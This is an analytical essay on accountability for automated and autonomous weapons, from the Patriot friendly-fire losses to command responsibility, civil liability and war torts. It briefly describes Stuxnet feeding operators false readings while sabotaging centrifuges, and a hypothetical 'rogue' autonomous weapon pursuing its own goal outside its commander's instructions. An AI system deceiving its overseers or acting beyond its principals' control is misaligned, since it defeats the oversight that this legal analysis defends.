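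The tactical director, who controlled engagements from the battalion's command post, gave the batteries the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot it in the rush. The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker to find its target and hit it directly. Near the predicted position, the seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up White's aircraft instead, and the impact killed him.

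The official account puts more blame on the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that, according to the military investigation, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if ordinary practice had drifted from the written procedures.

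The standby order failed because it depended on one person remembering which mode the batteries were in. With the computers in automatic mode, ordering the launchers from standby to ready also allowed them to fire. If the crews had also switched to semi-automatic mode, the tactical director's order would only have readied the launchers, as he intended, and someone would have had to decide separately to fire.

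After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled air defence in the war, withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire even in self-defence, so a battery could engage only with specific permission. This almost took the system out of use, since a ballistic missile would often arrive before a battery could get permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions still applied.

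### What else commanders could have done

The Air Force could have imposed the same restriction ten days earlier, and White would probably have lived. But Iraq was still firing missiles then, and the coalition feared that some carried chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, almost certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth, and none of the missiles killed anyone.

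The case against the Patriots rested on the number of coalition aircraft in the sky. These aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in the same month, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. The two wrongful shootdowns were a tiny fraction of those flights, but they made up nearly a fifth of the eleven targets that the batteries engaged.

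Commanders had several options between carrying on as before and a near-total ban:

| Measure | Likely effect on the two losses | Cost in missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to Iraq's known weapons | Might have saved the Tornado; no help to the F/A-18, which died because of a false ballistic-missile track | Small, unless Iraq had a missile nobody knew about |
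| Load the missing Mode 1 codes | Would have improved the Tornado's chances | None |
| Semi-automatic mode | No help to the Tornado, whose attackers chose to fire; would probably have stopped the F/A-18 launch | Crews may react too slowly to ballistic missiles |
| Launchers on standby (adopted after the Tornado) | Failed to save the F/A-18 | A delay before firing |
| No firing without Air Force permission (adopted after the F/A-18) | Would probably have saved both | Permission may come too late |

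Changing the criteria in the software might have taken too long. In 1991 the engineers wrote their correction in five days, but it took another ten to reach Dhahran. In 2003 only ten days passed between the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18. But commanders could change the rules of engagement, the operating mode and the status of the launchers by order.

The two losses also had different technical causes. A commander who had investigated the Tornado loss thoroughly and corrected everything the board later criticised would still have had no protection against ghost tracks. Information about the anti-radiation criteria was relevant to only one of these dangers, whereas the fact that the Patriot was killing friendly aircraft was relevant to both. That favours limiting the weapon's ability to fire at all while the investigation goes on. The standby order did this, and in that respect the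 commanders of 2003 did better than Strugar, who relied on orders that had already failed. However, they apparently did not make sure that everyone who would use the new arrangement understood it.

### Why people supervise automation badly

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that the Army had naively trusted the system, failed to prepare its crews to oversee it, and not recognised that supervising an automated weapon differs from operating one by hand.

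The underlying difficulty is that people cannot stay vigilant for hours while waiting for a rare event. Long periods without error make them complacent, so they skip checks. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias, and the Army had encouraged it by teaching crews that the Patriot was reliable. Someone who has only been watching also takes longer to notice a problem and work out what is going on, which matters a great deal when the whole engagement lasts a minute. Operators also lose skills because the machine does the routine work through which they used to practise.

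Automation therefore tends to increase the training operators need, because they must understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong. After 1991, however, the Army cut training and assigned less experienced crews to the system. Its inquiry after the 2003 losses criticised "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automatic weapon.

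After 2003, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions and used scenarios like the two losses to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. But training did not get much longer, and crews still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

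Hawley would keep automatic mode, because a crew that checked every shot would be overwhelmed by a mass ballistic missile attack. He thinks crews need to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. That is good advice for an army with years to prepare, but it is little help to a commander who must decide by the next morning what to do with the crews on hand.

### The acquisition explanation

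Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks accounts like this start too late, because the important mistakes came years before the war, when the Pentagon bought the software. The Pentagon used a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements first, the contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the result only near the end. By then a fundamental redesign is too expensive, so the army fields the system anyway and leaves crews to cope with the faults.

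Ding argues that better crews could have done little, because the IFF failures left them without the time or information to overrule the computer. The pre-war warnings fit this argument well. He concedes that the ghost tracks are harder to explain this way, since they came from an interaction between radars that developers would have struggled to foresee. More realistic tests might have helped, though. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2010 that a recent trial was the first operational test to combine the air pictures of two batteries and present them to a battalion.

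Ding and Hawley disagree mostly about emphasis. Hawley also criticises the waterfall process, and much of Ding's evidence comes from him. They do differ on how much better training could have achieved, and the individual cases favour Hawley's view. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have held fire if their training had covered false alarms, and a tactical director who knew what "ready" meant in automatic mode would not have given that order.

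Ding also attributes the Dhahran failure to the distance between soldiers and software contractors, and argues that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented it. This seems too strong. The designers' assumption about running times did cause the fault, but by 21 February an Army office understood it and was writing to the crews about it. Stating the 20-hour limit in that message would probably have prevented the failure.

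The acquisition argument matters to the duty to intervene mainly because it shows how little of the fault a field commander can repair. Nobody was going to redesign the Patriot between 23 March and 2 April 2003. The commanders could only restrict how crews used it, but they could do that however old the fault was.

### Who answered for the losses

Command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and there was none here because mistakenly killing aircrew on one's own side is not a war crime. The rules on attacks chiefly protect civilians and others who are out of the fight. Any consequences were a matter for military discipline.

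An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted and released its findings more than 20 months after White's death, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. The tactical director was the only person singled out for blame, although the testers' unheeded findings and the decisions to cut training dated back years.

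CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that all six crew members ejected safely. A press report attributed the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter jet, but Janes describes that report as uncorroborated. It is not clear that automation played any part.

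## The argument that nobody answers for a robot's first unlawful killings

Nobody stood trial for the Patriot shootdowns, which were not war crimes. But an autonomous weapon might kill civilians or surrendering soldiers, and there might still be nobody to convict. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made this a moral argument against using such weapons at all. Human Rights Watch made a legal version in 2015, and writers still repeat the argument, for example in Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026).

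Both arguments are mostly about what a weapon does before anyone has reason to expect it. The duty to intervene starts with a warning, so how much they matter to that duty depends on how late the warning comes.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow, a philosopher, imagined a drone run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The drone attacks for a reason, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when a drone does it.

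His main premise is that an army can fight justly only if there is somebody to hold responsible for the people it kills. He thought armies owed their enemies this much as a minimum of respect, and that rules such as distinction would mean little without it. He allowed for accidents that are nobody's fault. His objection was to any type of weapon whose killings typically leave nobody responsible. He then considered three candidates:

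1. **The programmers.** They are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then the responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
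2. **The commander.** Armies prefer this answer, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage already answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepted it for the weapons of 2007, which he thought raised no new problem. He rejected it for a machine that really chooses its own targets, since the commander's orders would influence its choices without determining them.
3. **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require some way to punish it, and he assumed that punishment must involve suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had done the machine a serious wrong if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone.

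Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible. He concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

He did not think requiring human approval would solve the problem for long. Air combat was getting too fast for people, an enemy could attack the radio link that approval depends on, and once one country had weapons that worked without approval, others would have a strong incentive to follow.

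Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle the question, because a hierarchy already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. Other philosophers argue that a commander has enough control if they control the outcome of a mission in a more abstract sense, even without approving each attack.

This second reply becomes more convincing the more the commander knows. Suppose the drone bombs the surrendering soldiers on Monday, and on Tuesday the commander sends it out again with the same software. The commander still can't determine what it will choose, but does decide whether to send it, and knows what it did last time. Blaming the commander for a second massacre seems much fairer than blaming them for the first. Sparrow (2016) later accepted, in *Robots and respect*, that there is an ethical case for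 autonomous targeting in at least some settings.

### Four obstacles to command responsibility

Human Rights Watch wrote *Mind the Gap* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Their lawyers first considered direct liability, and concluded that a person who deploys a fully autonomous weapon is directly guilty of what it does only if he or she intended to commit a crime with it. They then turned to command responsibility and found four obstacles:

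1. **There is no underlying crime.** A robot has no intentions, so it can do everything that a war criminal does without committing a war crime.
2. **The commander may not know.** A commander would actually know of a coming attack only if the weapon reported its target before firing. More often, the question would be whether earlier information had put the commander on notice.
3. **The commander may be unable to punish or prevent.** Punishing a robot is pointless, so only prevention is left, and the weapon may act too fast for anyone to interrupt it. Judges who know little about software may also hesitate to question a commander who says that the weapon's behaviour was unforeseeable.
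4. **The commander may lack effective control.** Communications can fail, and programming errors or mechanical faults can make it impossible to call off an attack. A commander is not liable as a superior for anything that happens during such a period.

When a soldier commits a crime that the commander had no reason to expect, a court can still convict the soldier. Human Rights Watch argued that with a robot, there would be nobody to convict until the commander was on notice. During this "accountability-free period", the robot could kill unlawfully again and again while nobody was yet obliged, or perhaps even able, to stop it.

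Even under this argument, a commander who has notice would have to take necessary and reasonable measures against foreseeable criminal acts by the robots. But this is in tension with the point about underlying crimes. If a robot cannot commit a crime, its commander can never be liable as its superior, however many warnings the commander receives, and the period without accountability never ends. Human Rights Watch reached the question of notice only by setting that point aside. Lawyers also dispute whether a weapon can be a subordinate. Even if it can't, a commander who knowingly sends out a dangerous weapon may be directly liable for the attack, particularly in a court that treats recklessness as enough.

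### Four questions about notice

Human Rights Watch asked four questions about when a commander would be on notice, and left them open:

- Would knowledge of one robot's past unlawful acts give notice of a risk from that robot only, or from all robots of the same make, model or programming?
- Would knowledge of one type of unlawful act, such as mistaking a civilian for a combatant, give notice of other types, such as misjudging whether a future strike is proportionate?
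- Would fully autonomous weapons be predictable enough to give commanders the required notice of potential risk?
- Would liability depend on how well the particular commander understood the complexities of programming and autonomy?

The case law on human troops suggests answers, though no court has applied it to a robot.

One unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon should normally put the commander on notice about every weapon that runs the same software. The judges in Strugar counted the November shelling as a warning partly because the same battalion took part in the December attack. Shared software makes that kind of inference stronger, because two drones with the same programming will tend to respond to the same scene in the same way, unless, for example, one has a damaged camera or has learned something different in the field. Until someone examines the drone that killed, the commander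 can't tell whether the fault is in that machine or in all of them. That uncertainty is enough for notice, because information only has to be alarming enough to justify further inquiry. If the inquiry finds a damaged camera, the other drones can go back into use.

The Krnojelac judgment requires a warning to indicate the type of crime, which seems to mean that one type of error would not warn a commander of another. But a weapon that mistakes civilians for combatants will also undercount the civilians near a target, and so misjudge proportionality. A weapon that misjudges proportionality may still identify everyone correctly and accept too many civilian deaths. Whether one error warns of another therefore depends on whether the same part of the system produces both, which is a question for engineers.

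**Predictability.** A commander can be on notice of a risk without being able to predict any particular attack. But knowing that autonomous weapons are unpredictable in general cannot be enough to put a commander on notice. Crootof (2016) points out in *War Torts* that commanders would then always be on notice, just as they would be if it were enough to know that any soldier might commit a crime. The warning has to come from something this type of weapon has done, in combat or in a test.

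Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, thinks that the "should have known" standard may presume more understanding of the programming than commanders of autonomous weapons can realistically have, and mentions a proposal to give them rigorous technical training. This worry is reasonable before the first incident. After it, a commander can understand a report that the weapon has killed a family without reading code, and can stand the weapon down even though reprogramming it takes a specialist.

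### How long the period before notice would last

Human Rights Watch did not estimate the length of the accountability-free period. If a weapon sends back video and someone reviews it, the period could end within hours. The coalition knew about the Tornado the day a Patriot shot it down. But a munition that loses contact after launch may leave no record except the damage, and the first warning may be a news report or a family's complaint weeks later.

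The harm done in the meantime depends on how many weapons are in use. On average:

further unlawful attacks before notice = attacks per day × share that are unlawful × days until someone reports the first

Suppose one attack in 100 is unlawful and three weeks pass before a report reaches the commander. A single drone that attacks once a day would make an average of 0.21 further unlawful attacks in that time, so there would probably be none. A fleet that makes 100 attacks a day would average 21 unlawful ones. Human Rights Watch's worry about repeated killings is therefore most serious for large fleets that nobody checks on, and an army can shorten the delay by checking what its weapons have hit.

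Testing also helps, but less than one might hope. If a weapon's true error rate is one in 100, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without an error is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean trials are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but in a fleet making 100 attacks a day, a rate just below that still means nearly one unlawful attack a day on average. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war, which they may not.

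Tests that find a fault can put people on notice before anyone has died. Before the Patriot shot down the Tornado, Army testers knew that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, so anyone who had those results was on notice before the first death. Under the Čelebići ruling, the information only has to have been available to the commander, even if the commander never read it. A test report that stays with the manufacturer or in a distant office is less likely to count.

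The claim that nobody would have a duty during this period is too strong. The commander may not yet be liable as a superior, but other duties do not depend on notice:

- Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances.
- The rule of precautions applies to every attack, including the weapon's first.
- Under Article 87, commanders must make sure that the troops under their command know their obligations under the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol.

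Dickinson (2018) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that lawyers have overlooked the importance of administrative accountability, which does not require a criminal conviction. An army could, for instance, discipline an officer who never arranged for anyone to check the weapon's strikes.

Human Rights Watch also used the tribunals' standard, which does not punish a superior merely for failing to look for warnings. On the stricter reading of "should have known" in the Rome Statute, a commander who launched such weapons and took no steps to learn what they hit could not rely on that ignorance. The commander also always has some ability to prevent the harm, by not using the weapon. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this but argued that holding the weapon back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That argument holds before the first unlawful killing but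 is much weaker afterward, when another is easier to foresee.

### Whether human mistakes go unpunished too

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and feels no negative emotions. Real soldiers are often frightened and exhausted and make bad decisions. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do.

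Heller points out that the law already leaves many wrongful deaths unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank commits no war crime. Nor does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

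This answers part of Human Rights Watch's case. The group's example of an unlawful act is a robot that mistakes a civilian for a combatant, and a soldier who honestly made the same mistake would usually not be a war criminal either. It answers Sparrow less well, because his example is a drone that knowingly bombs people who are surrendering. A soldier who did that would be guilty, so replacing the soldier with a machine removes someone a court could have convicted.

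Heller's comparison also gives a commander much less of an excuse after the first incident. He excuses the soldier with the faulty missile only if the soldier "did not suspect that it might malfunction". A soldier who has read a report on the first failure and fires another missile of the same type may well suspect that it might malfunction too.

Bo replied to Heller in 2025 in the same journal, the *Harvard National Security Journal*. Her article, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She asks whether armies too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. Many people contribute to a strike, and each can blame somebody else. The officer who approved it can blame the intelligence, for example, and the analyst can blame pressure from the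 officer. AI may make this worse by adding more people to the process, including programmers and the workers who label training data.

Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison properly. Many armies plan to use AI together with people, which makes it hard to separate human errors from machine errors. There are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. And a weapon's accuracy in tests depends on the test data, so it may be a poor guide to the weapon's accuracy on a new battlefield.

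She expects criminal law to move towards punishing omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and asking whether the risk was foreseeable. If she is right, an earlier incident would become important evidence, because it makes the next one foreseeable. But she also warns against blaming people just because they were nearest. People kept blaming pilots for some aviation accidents even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. The Army board that recommended reprimanding only the Patriot's tactical director may have made the same mistake.

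Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered most of Bo's points but did not directly address the one about accountability. He argued that the objection to testing applies equally to soldiers, since no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. He also said that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must always show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers in the particular situation.

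A state that accepted Heller's test would have to make its case again before reusing a weapon that had just killed civilians, because the killing is new evidence about the weapon's reliability. Heller does not say this, but it seems to follow from where he puts the burden of proof.

### Why civil suits in the United States usually fail

If no court will convict anyone, the victims' families may try to sue. Human Rights Watch looked mainly at the United States, because its courts are unusually open to plaintiffs, and concluded that such suits would probably fail even there.

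The leading example is *Koohi v. United States*. On 3 July 1988 the American warship Vincennes, which had pursued gunboats into Iranian waters, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system was in a semi-autonomous mode and mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The crew authorised the launch even though other data suggested the aircraft was no threat. Relatives of the dead sued the United States and the weapon's manufacturer, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that both were immune.

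People can sue the American government only where it has consented to it. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries, but with exceptions, and three of them cover most of what an autonomous weapon might do:

- **Combatant activities.** Nobody can sue over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. This exception defeated the relatives in *Koohi*, although Congress had not declared war.
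- **Discretionary functions.** Nobody can sue over the government's policy choices, which would probably include the choice to buy an autonomous weapon or use it in a particular place.
- **Foreign countries.** Nobody can sue over injuries that arise abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States.

Manufacturers have similar protection. The combat exception shielded the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwait-Saudi border. A separate rule protects a company that built a weapon to precise government-approved specifications, unless it knew of a danger and deliberately failed to tell the government. That condition gives companies some reason to pass on warnings, which would put the military on notice sooner. The incentive is weak, though, because a company that hid a fault might still be immune if the weapon killed someone in combat.

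Even without immunity, the plaintiffs would have to show that the weapon was defective. A civilian death does not prove this, because the weapon might have worked as designed. The government could also call the design a state secret. Other countries also protect their armed forces from many such claims. In 2013 the British Supreme Court allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the government, but said that the government would remain immune for high-level policy decisions and decisions made in the heat of battle.

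### State responsibility and war torts

Iran also brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled it by agreeing to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting fault.

Iran's claim rested on state responsibility, the body of law that applies when one state wrongs another. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The law does not generally require a guilty mind. Crootof argues that whatever an autonomous weapon does is attributable to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is seen as a soldier or as equipment. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state is responsible because a commander authorised the weapon's use. It adds that if states ever field weapons that can rewrite their own rules,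 it might be fairer to treat those weapons like organs of the state.

A responsible state must make full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising. It may also have to offer guarantees that the breach will not happen again. These obligations apply from the first unlawful killing, even if no individual had any warning.

Crootof wants states to build on this law. She argues that criminal law can deal with someone who programs a weapon to commit atrocities, or who recklessly releases one in a city when it cannot tell civilians from combatants. The hard case is when nobody acts intentionally or recklessly. For example, a weapon armed with torpedoes might patrol an area for enemy warships and sink a cruise ship.

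She opposes closing this gap by making negligence a war crime. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and that prosecutors would bring cases only for political reasons or not at all. But her hard case can become an easy one when the commander has notice of the risk. By her definition, a reckless person knows the risk and takes it anyway. A commander who knew that the weapon had already sunk one cruise ship, and released it again unchanged in the same shipping lane, would fit that definition.

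For the hard cases she proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state must pay. Liability for autonomous weapons would be strict, so a state would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, unless it could show that the victim had knowingly assumed an unreasonable risk. Families would not have to prove who had been careless, which would be very difficult to do with complex software. Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use the weapon less often, whereas under a negligence rule a careful state could use it as much as it liked.

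Getting states to agree would be difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted that jurisdiction as generally compulsory. Crootof suggests a special tribunal with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims. She thinks states might accept this because they could pay without admitting to a crime. Some already pay voluntarily. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007.

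The proposal covers only unlawful harm, so no state owes reparation if a weapon kills civilians in a lawful attack, however many die. Crootof's later article, *War Torts* (2022), proposes extending liability to lawful but unintended harm.

War torts would compensate the first victims, for whom command responsibility does little, but would not in themselves require anyone to ground an autonomous weapon before it killed again. Crootof herself cites the observation that tort law puts a price on conduct while criminal law prohibits it. A state that found the weapon useful enough could pay for each unlawful killing and keep using it.

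## Can a weapon be a subordinate? An autonomous cyber weapon as the test case

Unlike war torts, command responsibility would put pressure on the commander personally. But it makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, and in these cases a machine did the killing.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, defend counting the machine as the subordinate. They consider software that, once released, finds and attacks targets on computer networks by itself. They apply each element of command responsibility in turn, which makes it easier to see which ones a machine can satisfy. Spadaro thinks the whole approach is mistaken, and her objections apply to autonomous weapons of every kind.

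### The commander's control

Soldiers are subordinates even though they make many decisions for themselves. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, this is because they act within a system of command, in which superiors train them, set their objectives and limits, receive their reports and correct them. An autonomous weapon operates within such a system too. The commander controls it by technical means rather than personal and institutional ones, but Buchan and Tsagourias think this relationship is similar enough to the one between commander and soldier for the same law to apply.

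The law also requires effective control. The trial judges in Bemba listed signs of it, such as the power to issue orders and to withdraw forces, and Buchan and Tsagourias find that most of them fit a cyber weapon. The commander's actual control depends on the weapon's design. Control is strong if the weapon can attack only certain targets on certain networks for a limited time, while someone watches it and can shut it down. Control is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to follow, sends back more data than anyone can read, or works inside a network that the commander cannot reach.

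Their example of an unreachable network is the Iranian nuclear plant at Natanz, which the computer worm Stuxnet sabotaged. The plant had no connection to the internet, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB stick. After that it needed no instructions:

1. It searched for particular models of Siemens industrial controller, which ran the centrifuges that enriched the uranium.
2. It recorded the sensor readings while the controllers were working normally.
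3. It reprogrammed the controllers to spin the centrifuges too fast and for too long, which destroyed many of them.
4. Meanwhile, it fed the plant's staff false readings, so they thought that nothing was wrong.

Whoever released Stuxnet could not communicate with it afterwards. This raised no question of war crimes, because there was no armed conflict at the time. But suppose an army releases a similar worm during a war to disable an arms factory, and the worm also attacks a hospital whose generators use the same controllers. The army had complete control over the worm until someone plugged in the USB stick carrying it, then lost all control. International courts require a superior to have had control when the crime took place, so the commander would have a defence because nobody could control the weapon by then.

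Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the duty to control a weapon continues after launch. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment where the commander has no control over it, cannot reliably predict it or has not tested it. It makes more sense to read this as requiring commanders who give up control at launch to compensate beforehand, by testing the weapon and limiting its targets. A literal requirement of control would rule out artillery shells, which nobody can steer after firing but which are acceptable because they are predictable. A worm that has already attacked a hospital needs more testing and tighter limits on its targets. Its commander cannot recall the copy inside the enemy's network, but can refuse to release another.

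When soldiers ignore orders, it suggests that their commander lacks effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias do not think this is true when a weapon does something unexpected, because it is still carrying out the order but has interpreted the information differently. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's instructions. The commander then has no effective control and so no command responsibility. A court might find it very hard to tell the two cases apart. If a weapon that learns has started attacking hospitals, the records may not show whether it misclassified them or acquired a new goal, and the commander's guilt could depend on which it was.

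Programmers also decide much of what the weapon will do. Buchan and Tsagourias think that programmers within the chain of command normally strengthen the commander's control. In exceptional cases, they think an outside programmer could count as a second commander, if the programmer determined how the weapon would behave and the commander chose only when and where to use it, without questioning the programming. They would not count manufacturers or the officials who approve weapons as commanders, because these people have no command over how the weapons are used.

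### What puts the commander on notice

Some weapons could report each target before attacking it. If a report identified a civilian network and the attack went ahead, a court could infer that the commander knew a crime was about to be committed. Buchan and Tsagourias would not draw that inference if the reports were incomplete or unintelligible, or if the weapon attacked within nanoseconds. Even if a report arrives after the attack, the commander then knows what the weapon has done.

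They also list several kinds of information that should alert a commander to future crimes:

- The weapon mistook a civilian network for a military one, either in a training exercise or in the field.
- A technical report found that its software was defective.
- Journalists or a cyber security company reported defects, vulnerabilities or erratic behaviour.

They are applying the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard, but much of this would satisfy the older tribunals too, since the Čelebići judges required only that general information be available to the superior. The main limit is the Krnojelac judgment's requirement that a warning indicate the type of crime. A newspaper report that the weapon attacks civilian networks meets that requirement, but a report that it behaves erratically may not, unless it gives some idea of what the weapon does wrong.

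Zamani worried that the standard presumes more technical understanding than commanders can realistically have. Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept this as an excuse. They cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, according to which a negligent failure to understand such operations never justifies a lack of knowledge. In their view, commanders must learn what their weapons can and cannot do and question the information the weapons produce.

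Commanders must also keep the software up to date. If a new version is better at telling civilian networks from military ones, and a commander could install it but does not, Buchan and Tsagourias think the commander should have known that the old version was more likely to attack civilians. This reasoning would not apply to the commander of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, because the corrected software had not yet arrived. Automatic updates could also make a weapon less able to comply with the law, so a commander who authorises them must exclude any that could have this effect.

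The commander only has to act reasonably. It may be unreasonable to expect anyone to foresee everything a weapon might do if it learns and adapts in an unfamiliar network. A commander who looks into a warning and reaches a wrong but reasonable conclusion is not liable, so one who receives a disturbing report has good reason to order a proper inquiry and keep a record of it.

### What the commander must then do

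Buchan and Tsagourias would require the commander to make sure before launch that the weapon works as expected, that outsiders cannot tamper with it, and that it can operate only in a limited area and for a limited time. The weapon should be able to recognise protected targets, and someone should supervise it in real time. The commander must understand the weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law and to step in if it does not, but need not check every line of code.

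A commander who learns after launch that the weapon is about to commit a crime must have it recoded or, if that is not enough, deactivated. Neither is possible if the weapon is inside a closed network. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that it may then be necessary and reasonable to warn the enemy that the weapon is on one of its networks.

This would be a lot to ask, since the enemy could then remove the weapon and study it. The appeal judges in Bemba's case allowed a commander to choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work, but here only one measure may work. The commander could still choose how much to reveal. In the hospital example, it might be enough to tell the other side to disconnect the hospital's controllers, without mentioning the factory.

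After a crime, the commander has a duty to repress it. The Bemba trial judges defined "repress" to include restraining and holding back, which a commander can do to a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that the commander must correct the fault or refer it to people who can. If nobody can correct it immediately, the commander must remove the weapon from the field until it is safe to use again, which amounts to standing it down.

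A cyber weapon's damage may be discovered only after the commander who launched it has left the post. International courts have refused to hold a new commander liable for crimes that subordinates committed before he or she took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree and argue that a successor who learns of past crimes must reassess, reprogram or decommission the weapon.

A successor who uses the weapon again is in a worse position, because any new crimes happen under his or her own command. The old incident then serves as the warning, and the disagreement about successors no longer matters. It also does not matter for a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does nothing until some condition is met. If a new commander discovers that a predecessor planted one that will attack civilians, the crime has not yet happened, and the new commander must take reasonable steps to prevent it.

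### Whether an unlawful act is enough

This leaves the problem that Human Rights Watch set aside, the lack of an underlying crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around it. The first is to argue that a machine can have the necessary state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur, and a weapon can detect circumstances and be programmed to recognise the consequences of an attack. The second, which they prefer, is to read "crime" in Article 28 as meaning only the unlawful act. An attack on a civilian network would then be enough, whether or not the attacker had the necessary state of mind.

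They give several reasons for this reading:

- A superior can be liable without knowing which subordinates committed the crime, and nobody can establish the state of mind of unidentified people.
- The duty to prevent a crime arises before the crime is complete.
- Tribunals have applied command responsibility to inchoate crimes, which are punishable even though the intended harm may never happen.
- If a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, the superior who failed to prevent it is still liable, even though the soldier is not.

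Most of the arguments that a subordinate need not have intended the crime are weak. If unidentified soldiers line up prisoners and shoot them, a court can infer the soldiers' intent to kill from the shooting itself. The duty to prevent a crime arises before the crime occurs, but that does not show that a commander can be guilty if no crime follows. Inchoate crimes such as attempts are poor evidence because they usually require intent. The example of a mentally impaired soldier is stronger.

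Their reading also depends on what command responsibility punishes. In the 2005 case of Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander, the ICTY's trial judges held that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, not as though he had committed the crimes himself. If that is right, the subordinate's guilt matters less. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" their forces' crimes, which suggests that they share responsibility for the crimes themselves.

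### Why Spadaro rejects the analogy

Spadaro argues that command responsibility concerns relations between people. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons", and several of the signs of control that the Bemba judges identified, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people. Others, such as the power to withdraw, apply to every weapon an army has, and nobody considers an ordinary gun a subordinate. She cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but she does not think these perceptions change a weapon's legal status.

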